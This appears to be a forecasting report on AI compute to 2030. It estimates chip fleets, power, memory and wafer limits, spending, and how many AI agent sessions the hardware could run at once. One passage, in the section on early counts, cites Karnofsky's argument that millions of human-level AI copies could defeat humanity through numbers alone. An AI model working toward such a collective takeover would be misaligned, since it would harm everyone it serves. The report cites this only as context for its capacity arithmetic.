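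Efficiency gains kept data centres' electricity demand nearly flat for most of the 2010s, as companies moved work from half-idle server rooms into large cloud data centres. Masanet and colleagues found in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 while doing more than six times as much computing. Forecasts that extended this trend would soon have been too low. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centres' electricity use rose from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023.

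In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would use just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2026. Subtracting the 160 TWh it expected for mining leaves about 640 TWh for data centres. Its current projection implies about 560 TWh for 2026, so the forecast was roughly 15% too high. In April 2025 it projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, and the figure for 2025 was within 2% of the path it had projected. It now projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030.

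The IEA's totals have been steadier than forecasts of AI power partly because AI was a small share of them. In 2025 ordinary data centres used more than half of the electricity, and their demand grows slowly. As AI's share grows, errors in chip forecasts will affect the total more.

Grid requests are the least reliable evidence of future demand, partly because developers may propose one project in several places. In late 2025 the Texas grid operator had requests from large new customers for more than 200 GW, over twice the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Developers also request the most power a site might draw. In Epoch AI's 2024 report, the Virginia utility Dominion puts data centres' average use at 60% of capacity, while the experts Epoch AI consulted put it at 40% to 50%. Treating requested capacity as average use would overstate demand by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 even if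 developers built every site.

### Sites promised and sites opened

No public record seems to compare promised and actual opening dates across many sites. The best small test is Epoch AI's November 2025 list of five American sites it expected to reach 1 GW, including cooling, between January and July 2026. A year later, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly passed 1 GW, and OpenAI's Abilene site was at about that level. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus appear to have been a little short.

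Data centre owners also miss their target dates. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Colossus 2 would reach 1.5 GW in April, but in September it was at about 1.3 GW with cooling. These delays are months long, and all five sites exist.

Even with the delays, the largest sites have grown faster than the earlier trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 systems, found that the computing power of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The largest system in February 2025 had 200,000 H100e, so at that rate the largest would have reached about 1 million by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million. It also estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction has already begun on most of the sites that will matter in 2028.

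### Do the errors continue in 2026?

Forecasts of chips and spending are still too low. Analysts raised their estimate of the big cloud companies' 2026 spending by 50% in the first half of the year. The companies raised their own plans by less. Between February and the autumn, three of them raised their plans by 10% to 12%: Amazon from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet from about $180 billion to $200 billion, and Meta from about $125 billion to $140 billion.

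A few forecasters expected growth to slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that it would because companies now have to build data centres and fabs rather than rent spare chips. Sales have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with only weak signs of a slowdown. By July 2026, Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips.

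Grid requests and announced projects still overstate future power use, but the 2024 and 2025 forecasts of AI power were too low by a factor of about 1.7 to 2 within two years. Although chips have become more efficient, sales of computing power have grown faster than efficiency. The power needed by all chips sold more than doubled in the year to mid-2026.

### How wide a range to allow

No AI chip forecast in the table is four years old. One way to estimate the error over four years is to assume that each forecast's error keeps compounding at its average rate so far.

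| Forecast | Error so far | Time elapsed | Error after four years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, June 2023, accelerator sales | 2.2 times too low | 2.5 years | 3.5 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024, US AI power | 1.7 times too low | 2 years | 2.9 times |
| Analysts, 2024 or 2025, capital spending | 1.25 times too low | 1 year | 2.4 times |
| Dean, 2025, fleet | 1.25 times too low | 1.7 years | 1.7 times |
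| IEA, 2024, all data centres | 1.15 times too high | 3 years | 1.2 times |
| EPA, 2007, US data centres | 1.4 times too high | 4 years | 1.4 times |

All but one of these six forecasts were within a factor of three of the actual figure. That range is slightly narrower than the one Epoch AI gave in 2024, which ran from a fifth of its central figure to four times it. It is a judgement based on six forecasts, not a measured confidence interval. The four forecasts that were too low all date from the same boom, so they count for less than four independent tests. The list also includes forecasts that people remember because they were wrong.

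Forecasters underestimated the growth in AI chips when AI used a small share of the world's wafers and memory, and suppliers could shift capacity from other products. Suppliers now have less capacity left to shift, and new fabs take years to build, so a careful forecast made in 2026 is less likely to be three times too low than one made in 2023. An overestimate is harder to rule out, because no forecast of AI chips has yet been tested by a fall in demand. In the earlier example of a bust in 2028, the 2030 fleet is about a fifth of what continued doubling would produce.

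## How large could the fleet be in 2030, and which limit binds first?

The world's AI fleet will probably hold between 200 million and 900 million H100e at the end of 2030, up from about 50 million at the end of 2026. A reasonable middle estimate is 450 million. HBM is likely to be the tightest limit through 2027. After that, forecast data centre construction would support fewer chips than the memory makers' planned output would, but builders have beaten such forecasts before.

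### Where simple extrapolation leads

Companies had bought about 31 million H100e by mid-2026. Small differences in the growth rate from then on would lead to very different fleet sizes by the end of 2030.

| Growth per year | Increase by the end of 2030 | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 190 million H100e |
| 2 times | 23 times | 700 million H100e |
| 2.5 times | 62 times | 1.9 billion H100e |

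Even raising the annual growth factor from 2.0 to 2.1 makes the 2030 fleet 25% larger. The fleet grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, so the last row roughly continues the present pace. That pace would require sales of about 1.1 billion H100e in 2030 alone.

Such a fleet would be hard to power. Chips sold in 2026 need about 1,040 W per H100e, including cooling. If that figure falls by a quarter each year, it will be about 330 W for chips sold in 2030. Even then, the whole fleet would need sites with about 800 GW of capacity, nearly eighteen times Britain's peak demand.

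Bank of America forecasts data centre spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*. The 2026 figure works out to $33,000 for each of the 30 million H100e sold that year. If the cost per H100e falls 30% a year, it will reach $8,000 in 2030. At that price, the chips sold in 2030 would cost about $9 trillion, or 8% of the current world economy, so growth will almost certainly slow before then.

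### What forecasters projected in 2026

Most forecasts are in gigawatts or dollars. The table below converts them to H100e, assuming that owners will have replaced all chips sold before 2026, that chips sold in 2026 will still use 31 GW, and that newer ones will average 450 W per H100e. This conversion would overstate China's capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about European AI policy, puts China's share of AI computing at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power per H100e.

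The highest forecast of the fleet comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its latest figure, given in a draft of the Europe 2031 forecast, is 300 GW by 2030, down from the 435 GW it projected in 2025. Europe 2031 expects growth in gigawatts to slow from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines.

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) adds up the plans of 14 large companies and 38 smaller operators. Its starting figure of 2.3 GW today can't be the whole fleet, because OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, according to Epoch AI. The 150 GW forecast may also be too low because the count is incomplete.

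The market researcher Dell'Oro expects nearly 200 GW of new data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI buildout drives USD $120 billion data centre surge*). The table counts this as computing equipment, adds 30% for cooling and assigns three-quarters of the total to AI.

Other forecasts cover yearly production or sales. The energy research firm Enverus projects that chip makers will produce 25 GW of AI chips in 2030. S&P Global (2026) expects AI infrastructure revenue to rise from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, with inference overtaking training in 2027. The Futurum Group expects sales of $842 billion for GPUs and custom AI chips in 2030. The table assumes that the price of each H100e falls 30% a year.

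| Forecast | What it projects for 2030 | Converted to H100e |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | AI data centres draw 66 GW on average, or 94 GW at peak | Fleet of 170 million |
| Structure Research | 150 GW of AI data centres | Fleet of 290 million |
| Dell'Oro | Nearly 200 GW of new data centres since 2025 | Fleet of 450 million |
| AI Futures Project | 300 GW of AI computing | Fleet of 630 million |
| Enverus | 25 GW of AI chips made in the year | 100–150 million sold |
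| Futurum Group | $842 billion of GPUs and custom chips | 200 million sold |
| S&P Global | $868 billion of AI infrastructure revenue | 290 million sold |

The range for Enverus reflects doubt about whether its gigawatts cover only the chips or also their servers. Enverus puts 2023 production at 1.2 GW, which falls between the roughly 0.9 GW that the chips sold that year drew by themselves and the 1.7 GW they drew with their servers.

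AI companies want much more capacity than these forecasts predict. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, which is twice what Enverus expects the whole industry to make. Digitimes, reporting on a talk by an AMD executive in March 2026, describes a "700GW constraint" on meeting demand in 2030. These figures reflect what companies hope to sell or use, and are little evidence of what suppliers can deliver.

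TSMC's forecast is more useful because the company has to spend money based on it. If its AI accelerator revenue grows as fast as it expects and the price of each H100e falls 30% a year, sales measured in H100e would grow about 2.2-fold a year until 2029.

### The lowest limit in each year

The next table estimates how many accelerators each input would allow companies to build and install. Every row starts from the roughly 30 million H100e sold in 2026.

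| Million H100e allowed in the year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52 | 90 | 156 | 270 |
| Packaging | 76 | 147 | 260 | 460 |
| Wafers, counting only processor dies | 63 | 131 | 273 | 570 |
| Wafers, on Patel's count of EUV machines | 54 | 95 | 163 | 275 |
| Power and data centres | 41 | 77 | 116 | 174 |
| Money | 62 | 129 | 266 | 550 |

The HBM and processor die rows grow steadily towards the middle estimates for 2030 in the earlier sections. The packaging row follows the planned CoWoS expansion until 2028, then assumes 25% growth a year. It also assumes that computing power per CoWoS wafer quadruples between 2026 and 2030. The money row extends Bank of America's forecast at the same growth rate, so it holds only if lenders remain willing to lend.

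The second wafer estimate comes from Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, reasons as follows:

1. One gigawatt of data centres filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory.
2. Together these take about 2 million EUV exposures.
3. One EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year. A gigawatt a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
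4. The world will have about 700 machines by 2030. If they made nothing but AI chips, they would support 200 GW of new capacity a year.

In the table, AI gets 31% of the machines in 2026, which matches estimated sales, and 45% in 2030, enough for about 90 GW of chips that year.

Patel's wafer count gives a much lower limit than the count based on processor dies. At about 570 W per H100e, it works out to only about 32 H100e per 3 nm wafer, compared with around 170 for Rubin's dies alone. Some of the difference comes from the general-purpose processors, switches and network chips that each rack also contains. But designers averaged at least 32 H100e per wafer in 2025 with much slower chips, so the true limit probably lies between the two rows.

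The number of EUV machines could also grow faster than Patel expects. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, reports that ASML plans to raise production capacity for its standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. That would mean roughly 90 machines, compared with Patel's estimate of 80. Eleven extra machines a year would raise the 2030 ceiling by only about 6%.

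AI's share of EUV machine capacity matters more. Europe 2031 calculates that the world's EUV machines could make 390 to 430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if half their capacity went to AI. Enverus expects AI's share to rise from 20–25% in 2025 to only about 30% by 2030. At that share, the same machines would make about 250 GW, well short of the 370 GW fleet that Europe 2031 projects.

The power row is the lowest throughout. Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 GW of capacity in 2026. If the country gets 72% of the world's AI chips, the world adds about 28 GW, close to the 31 GW that the year's chips need. In the power row, additions grow by 15% a year, which roughly matches Dell'Oro's forecast for the whole period. From 2028, the row also includes 8 GW a year that owners free up by replacing old chips and refitting the buildings.

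The power and HBM estimates for 2027 differ by less than the likely error in either. Companies can also take delivery of chips a few months before a site is ready. Memory will therefore probably limit how many chips are sold in 2027, while power affects how soon companies can use them. The gap is larger by 2030, when the power estimate allows only about two-thirds as many chips as the HBM estimate.

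Whether that gap is real depends on the accuracy of construction forecasts. Earlier forecasts of AI power were too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2 within two years. If the power row is too low by even a factor of 1.6, HBM is again the tighter limit in every year to 2030. Builders have beaten some timetables. For example, Epoch AI now expects Meta to finish its Hyperion site in 2028, but an earlier Epoch AI article cited late 2029 or 2030.

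### Do the agent forecasts fit the power forecasts?

Running as many AI agents as Li and Bye estimated in October seems to require far more electricity than the IEA expects. They calculated that hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so this equals 33 million to 167 million agents.

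These are numbers of agents, not chips, but the chip count can be estimated in two ways:

- **From memory.** HBM shipments of about 1.5 exabytes in 2025, growing 45% a year, add up to 6.8 exabytes over the three years. At 288 GB each, that is enough for 24 million GB300s.
- **From arithmetic speed.** Sales of 13 million H100e in 2025, 30 million in 2026 and 52 million in 2027 equal 38 million GB300s.

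The midpoint for 2027 is 31 million chips. Each draws about 1.9 kW, including its share of the server's power, so together they need about 60 GW. The IEA projects that AI demand will grow by only about 44 GW by 2030.

The two figures measure different things. The 60 GW is the most that the computing equipment could draw, while the 44 GW is an increase in average demand. Putting the chips on the IEA's basis takes four steps:

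1. If a fifth of the chips are still waiting for installation at the end of 2027, the rest need 48 GW.
2. Cooling and other overhead raise this to 62 GW.
3. If sites draw 70% of their peak on average, demand is about 44 GW.
4. Chips sold before 2025 add about 8 GW, for a total of roughly 51 GW after rounding.

The IEA projects that AI data centres will draw about 38 GW at the end of 2027. The estimate based on chips is therefore about a third higher. If sites used only 50% of their peak power on average, the two estimates would match. Some AI chips are also in ordinary data centres, which the IEA counts separately.

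The forecasts diverge much more after 2027. If AI were already drawing 51 GW by then, the IEA's 66 GW in 2030 would leave room for only 15 GW of growth over three years. That growth would require about 21 GW of new capacity, less than the world is adding in 2026 alone. By the IEA's figures, growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres would slow from 50% in 2025 to an average of 25% a year until 2030. If growth stayed at 50%, those sites would draw about 167 GW on average in 2030 and need about 240 GW of capacity.

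The IEA's low figure reflects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as electrical shortages. The agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

### How to tell which limit is binding

People who study different parts of the supply chain tend to name different limits. Each view predicts something that outsiders could check.

| Tightest limit | Who holds this view | What would support it |
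|---|---|---|
| HBM | Li and Bye, SK Hynix | HBM prices rise faster than wafer prices, and designers put less memory in each chip |
| Power | Morales, Structure Research (as one of the main limits) | Owners unplug working H100s to make room for newer chips |
| Wafers | Patel (from 2028 or 2029), Europe 2031 | AI designers order chips from older 7 nm factories |
| Packaging | Enverus (in the near term) | Finished dies pile up at TSMC while packaging prices rise |
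| Customers and lenders | The Information (lenders only) | Rents fall for old and new chips together, and buyers cancel orders |

The best way to tell whether power or chips are in short supply is to see whether owners retire their old chips. An H100 uses about twice as much site power per operation as a chip sold in 2027 will. If power were scarce and new chips plentiful, an owner could roughly double a site's output by replacing its H100s, whereas if chips were scarce, the owner would keep every H100 running.

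So far owners have kept their older chips. Patel said in March that AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to install and run over five years. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. High rents could reflect a shortage of buildings or power, because a rented chip comes with both. But customers were competing for the H100, an inefficient chip more than three years old, which suggests that they couldn't get enough new ones.

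Patel does not expect power to hold back the United States, because Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. He thinks companies might turn to 7 nm factories if desperate, but considers this unlikely because the chips would cost more and use more power. A return to 7 nm would therefore be strong evidence for his view that power is not the limit.

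Demand does not appear to be the tightest limit in late 2026, but it can change faster than factories can adjust. Epoch AI estimates that AI spending will approach $1 trillion in 2026. It argues that if the leading labs end up using most of the world's chips, spending would have to more than double every year to sustain their fourfold yearly growth. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

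### Could AI speed up the build-out?

AI could raise output from existing factories before 2030, but probably can't add many new ones. A factory has to be under construction by about 2027 to contribute much in 2030, so better planning tools in 2029 would come too late.

Yields offer the quickest gains. If AI helped TSMC raise the share of processor dies that work from 70% to 85%, each wafer would yield 21% more chips. If it helped memory makers cut the failure rate of each HBM layer from 2% to 1%, the share of twelve-layer stacks that work would rise from 78% to 89%, giving 13% more memory. If HBM is the limit, the fleet would grow by only 13% even with both improvements, because the extra processors would have no memory to go with them.

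Cutting a month from the five to six months it takes to turn a blank wafer into a finished chip would also make the 2030 fleet slightly larger, by about 5%, because a growing industry would deliver an extra month's output by the end of the year.

EUV machines show why physical production is hard to speed up. Patel says that each machine contains about 18 precisely layered mirrors, that Carl Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people making the mirrors, and that ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. AI could help design parts and find defects, but it can't quickly train more specialists or build more workshops.

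Suppliers' confidence in demand may matter as much as engineering. Patel describes a chain in which AI companies ask for a number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some suppliers further down plan for half. If AI earned enough money to convince those suppliers, they would expand sooner, but most of the resulting capacity would still arrive after 2030. A reasonable guess is that all these effects together would add 10% to 30% to the 2030 fleet, which would keep it within the range below.

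### Three fleets for 2030

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet at the end of 2030 | 200 million H100e | 450 million H100e | 900 million H100e |
| Growth from the end of 2026 | 1.4 times a year | 1.7 times a year | 2.1 times a year |
| Sales in 2027 | 40 million | 50 million | 59 million |
| Sales in 2030 | 40 million | 165 million | 460 million |
| Data centre capacity needed | 115 GW | 220 GW | 400 GW |
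| Spending in 2030 | $0.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| Main limit | Customers and lenders | HBM in 2027, then power | HBM |

The totals include retired chips. The capacity row assumes that owners have scrapped everything sold before 2026, which would lower each total by 20 million. The fleet has perhaps a one in five chance of ending up outside the 200–900 million range. If forecasting errors are as large as those since 2023, it could be anywhere from 150 million to 1.35 billion.

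In the **low** scenario, customers spend less on AI than investors hoped, and chip sales stay at 40 million H100e a year from 2027. Because each H100e keeps getting cheaper, spending on chips falls by about two-thirds between 2027 and 2030. A severe power shortage could produce a fleet of similar size even if demand did not fall, since the IEA's projection converts to about 170 million H100e.

In the middle case, HBM supply limits sales in 2027, and the pace of data centre construction limits them after that. Spending levels off at about $1.3 trillion a year and totals about $6 trillion over five years. At the 20% yearly return used earlier, owners would need to earn about $1.2 trillion from the hardware in 2030. If half of customers' spending went on hardware, AI revenue would have to reach $2.4 trillion, about twelve times its present level.

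In the **high** case, memory makers expand by 30% a year, give 60% of their wafers to HBM and avoid any further loss of output per wafer. Chip designers cut the memory per H100e by two-thirds from its 2025 level. Builders would need to provide more than four times the capacity implied by the IEA's projection, mostly through on-site generation and flexible grid connections. Sales would roughly double every year, still slower than their recent growth.

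## How many capable AI instances could run at once?

The chips installed by the end of 2030 could probably run 40 million to 190 million simultaneous sessions of a model as demanding as the best ones of 2026, or about 2 billion sessions of a less demanding model. Both figures use the middle fleet of 450 million H100e and assume that, on average, a quarter of it is serving users. The choice of model changes the count by a factor of ten or more, compared with less than five for the gap between the low and high fleets.

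### Early counts

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed that AI able to do almost any intellectual task a person can do would arrive around 2036. Using costs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argued that AIs with ordinary human abilities could be dangerous through numbers alone.

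The claim that the computing used to train a model could run 300 million copies of it for a year depends on how much more computing it takes to train the model than to run it. Those copies would run for a combined total of about 10 quadrillion seconds, so training would have to use as much computing as one copy uses in 300 million years.

Today's ratio is much lower. A site the size of Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100e, is equivalent to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At one to five frontier sessions per chip, a figure derived below, it could run 0.6 million to 3 million copies. If training took four months, the computing used for it could run a third as many copies for a full year. But Karnofsky was writing about a much larger training run. If a developer used 100 million H100e for a run in 2030, as Epoch AI thought possible in 2024, those chips could run perhaps 30 million to 170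 million copies.

Dean, in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, counted copies from memory instead. The calculation assumes a specialized inference chip that might exist in 2027, with 17.8 TB of memory, 720 TB/s of bandwidth and the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s:

1. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 TB.
2. After setting aside some memory for other uses, each chip has 11 TB left for KV caches. Dean puts that at 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens.
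3. A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies.
4. For each new token, a chip reads the weights and all the caches, about 16 TB. It can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

An operator could also spread one copy of the weights over ten chips and serve only ten sessions on it. Each session would then run at 1,350 tokens per second, but the thousand chips would serve only 1,000 sessions. Dean expected a leading AI company to choose a setup in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of that year. These would use 6% of the company's computing power. The forecast's summary gives a rounder figure of about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

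Dean's assumptions imply a cache of 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs, so the chip could probably hold many more sessions. But the assumed chip is very optimistic. It reads 7.2 TB/s per H100e, compared with 2.75 TB/s for Nvidia's Rubin.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He linked this to the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. At its planned 2027 size, Colossus 2 would hold about 1.8 million H100e, enough for 0.7 million to 3.6 million frontier sessions. Millions of instances could therefore run at ordinary speeds, but far fewer could run at the speeds Amodei describes.

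### Counting from tokens

Another method is to divide the number of tokens the chips can generate each second by the speed each user expects. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total token output per second of the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025. It assumed that all of them were in 72-chip racks serving Kimi K2.6, and that every user received at least 35 tokens per second.

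For a GB200 rack handling 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token replies, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Processing the prompts takes about 1 millisecond of the rack's arithmetic per session.
2. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack reads the 500 GB of weights 1,000 times. At 576 TB/s this takes 868 milliseconds, however many sessions share the reads.
3. Reading each session's own cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds.
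4. While the memory is busy with replies, the processors can work on the next prompts. Total output therefore rises with the number of sessions until the arithmetic runs out, at about 870 sessions.
5. This gives roughly 610,000 tokens per second in theory, or 400,000 after Epoch AI allows for the efficiency of real servers.

Beyond 870 sessions each one slows down, reaching 35 tokens per second at about 11,400 sessions, or 160 per chip.

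Epoch AI estimates that all 3.4 million chips together could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second per session, that is enough for 14 million sessions with 128,000-token prompts or 570 million with 8,000-token prompts, or about 4 and 168 per chip. Epoch AI based the short prompts on typical requests at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and used the long ones to represent heavy agent use.

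Making prompts 16 times as long cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 40. The cache grows in proportion to the text, but the computation needed to process a prompt grows faster, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

The low figure is too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI assumed single-turn requests, in which the server processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch before it writes 1,000. Agents return to the same session many times, so servers can reuse more than 95% of the text from the cache. By Epoch AI's method, reusing 95% would cut the computation per reply roughly sevenfold and allow about 30 sessions per chip.

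Memory bandwidth may then become the limit. At the 30% efficiency Epoch AI measured, a GB300 reads about 2.4 TB/s. A long session that rereads its 4.5 GB cache 35 times a second needs about 160 GB/s, so the bandwidth left after reading the weights supports about 14 such sessions. Speculative decoding can cut these reads by up to a factor of three. A fair estimate is therefore 14 to 30 long agent sessions per chip, which would raise the count for those 3.4 million chips from 14 million to between 50 million and 100 million.

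The GB200s and GB300s provided about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic speed at the end of 2025. Multiplying the counts by 2.5 to cover the whole fleet would overestimate the total, because many of the other chips are older and have slower links. Epoch AI's method is also less well supported at the scale of a full rack, because the largest Kimi tests used to calibrate its model ran on much smaller groups of chips.

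### Measuring agents on real hardware

The testing firm Artificial Analysis avoids most of these assumptions by measuring how many agents real servers can handle at once. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the test. The firm recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software projects, and it replays those sessions on the system it is testing. A session can have up to 200 turns. Requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens and average about 27,000.

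AgentPerf doubles the number of agents until the system misses a speed target, then finds the highest number the system can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. Three-quarters of requests have to meet the target speed, and 95% have to start their reply within 10, 5 or 3 seconds. Unlike most earlier tests, it lets operators reuse caches, use speculative decoding and split prefill from decode, as commercial services do. The firm keeps most of the recorded sessions private so that chip makers can't tune their systems to them.

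Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives these results for one speed target:

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt of chip power | 61,400 | 2,600 |

The target was probably one of the two slower speeds. If 57.5 agents each held 27,000 tokens and wrote 180 per second, with caches as compact as Kimi K2.6's, reading the caches alone would take about 9.8 TB/s, more than the chip's rated 8 TB/s. Speculative decoding would reduce this, but the total would still exceed the bandwidth that Epoch AI found such chips achieve.

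The gap between the GB300 and the H200 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. But the GB300 clearly runs more agents, and Nvidia says it runs up to 20 times as many per megawatt as the H200 at the fastest target. At 1.4 agents each, the roughly 4 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 would run fewer than 6 million DeepSeek agents, while the 1.5 million GB300s shipped by the end of that year would run 86 million.

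Artificial Analysis's agents-per-megawatt figure counts only the power used by the processor and its HBM, so it overstates how many agents a megawatt of data centre capacity could run. A GB300 draws about 1.9 kW including its share of the server, and 2.3 to 2.7 kW once cooling and other overhead are added. Each megawatt would therefore run about 21,000 to 25,000 of these agents, a little over a third of the headline figure.

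AgentX, the SemiAnalysis test of long coding sessions, covers more hardware than AgentPerf. SemiAnalysis spent over $3 million on the recorded sessions and runs the tests on more than 1,000 chips that together draw about 2 MW. The sessions reach a million tokens, compared with about 131,000 for AgentPerf's longest requests. AgentX also includes bursts of work from sub-agents, which a main agent launches to handle parts of its task, and measures how well servers move idle caches out of HBM. Longer sessions would lower the number of agents per chip. At Kimi's rate, a cache of a million tokens is 35 GB, so a GB300 could hold at most eight of them.

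### Counting from memory shipments

Li and Bye converted projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 into the number of GB300-class chips that the memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

The number of agents that could run at once depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 million to 170 million agents for frontier models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 million to 60 million. The same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

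An agent running all week works 4.2 times the hours of a full-time employee, so the frontier agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The DeepSeek agents could work as many hours as 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These estimates count only hours and assume that every agent always has work to do.

### How well the methods agree

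Li and Bye's figures are consistent with AgentPerf's. Running 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents at 57.5 per chip would take 33 million GB300s, which is within the range of 24 million to 38 million implied by estimates of memory and chip sales for the same three years. This agreement cannot be treated as independent evidence, because Li and Bye used serving benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, possibly including AgentPerf.

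Epoch AI's token method is a better check. It gives 168 sessions per chip at 8,000 tokens and 4 at 128,000. Assuming a power law between those points, a chip could run about 33 sessions at 27,000 tokens, the average in AgentPerf. Slowing each session from 35 to 20 tokens per second would raise that to about 58, close to the 57.5 AgentPerf measured. The agreement is partly luck, since the two methods used different models and only AgentPerf reused caches, but both suggest that one chip can run 30 to 60 agents on a large open model.

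Estimates for frontier models are much less certain because developers don't publish the models' sizes. Dividing Li and Bye's 30 million to 170 million agents by 33 million chips gives about one to five agents per chip. One rough check suggests this is too high, and another suggests it is too low.

Developers' prices suggest the count is too low. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. It guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is profit and that Kimi sells at close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about four times as expensive to run. If DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about as much to run as Kimi, a GB300 could handle roughly 15 sessions of GPT-5.5. Fable 5 may well be larger, and frontier agents often hold more text, so this doesn't rule out the lower figures.

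Anthropic's accounts instead suggest that real servers may fall short of the theoretical count. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, or $32 billion a year. If it had an average of 1.5 million to 2 million H100e and used 27% of them to serve customers, each GB300's worth of hardware earned $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Li and Bye's hardware would earn about $400,000 to $800,000 per chip at full use and today's prices. Idle time and discounts can explain much of the gap. One to five sessions per chip is still a reasonable estimate for the most demanding models, but an uncertain one.

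### Sessions on the 2030 fleet

Applying these figures to 2030 requires converting H100e into GB300 equivalents, which track agent capacity more closely. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e and reads its memory at 8 TB/s. Rubin has less memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so matching one GB300's bandwidth takes about 3 H100e of Rubin chips. At 3 H100e each, the low, middle and high fleets are equivalent to about 67 million, 150 million and 300 million GB300s.

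The table shows how many sessions each fleet could run if every chip served the same model all the time. "Reused" means the server keeps earlier text in the cache, and "reprocessed" means it processes that text again on every turn.

| Model | Text per session | Tokens per second, each | Sessions per GB300 | Low fleet | Middle fleet | High fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters | 8,000 tokens | 35 | 168 | 11 billion | 25 billion | 50 billion |
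| Kimi K2.6 | 8,000 tokens | 180 | 33 at most | 2.2 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27,000 on average | 20 or 60 | 57.5 | 3.9 billion | 8.6 billion | 17 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 128,000, reused | 35 | 20 | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 128,000, reprocessed | 35 | 4 | 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.3 billion |
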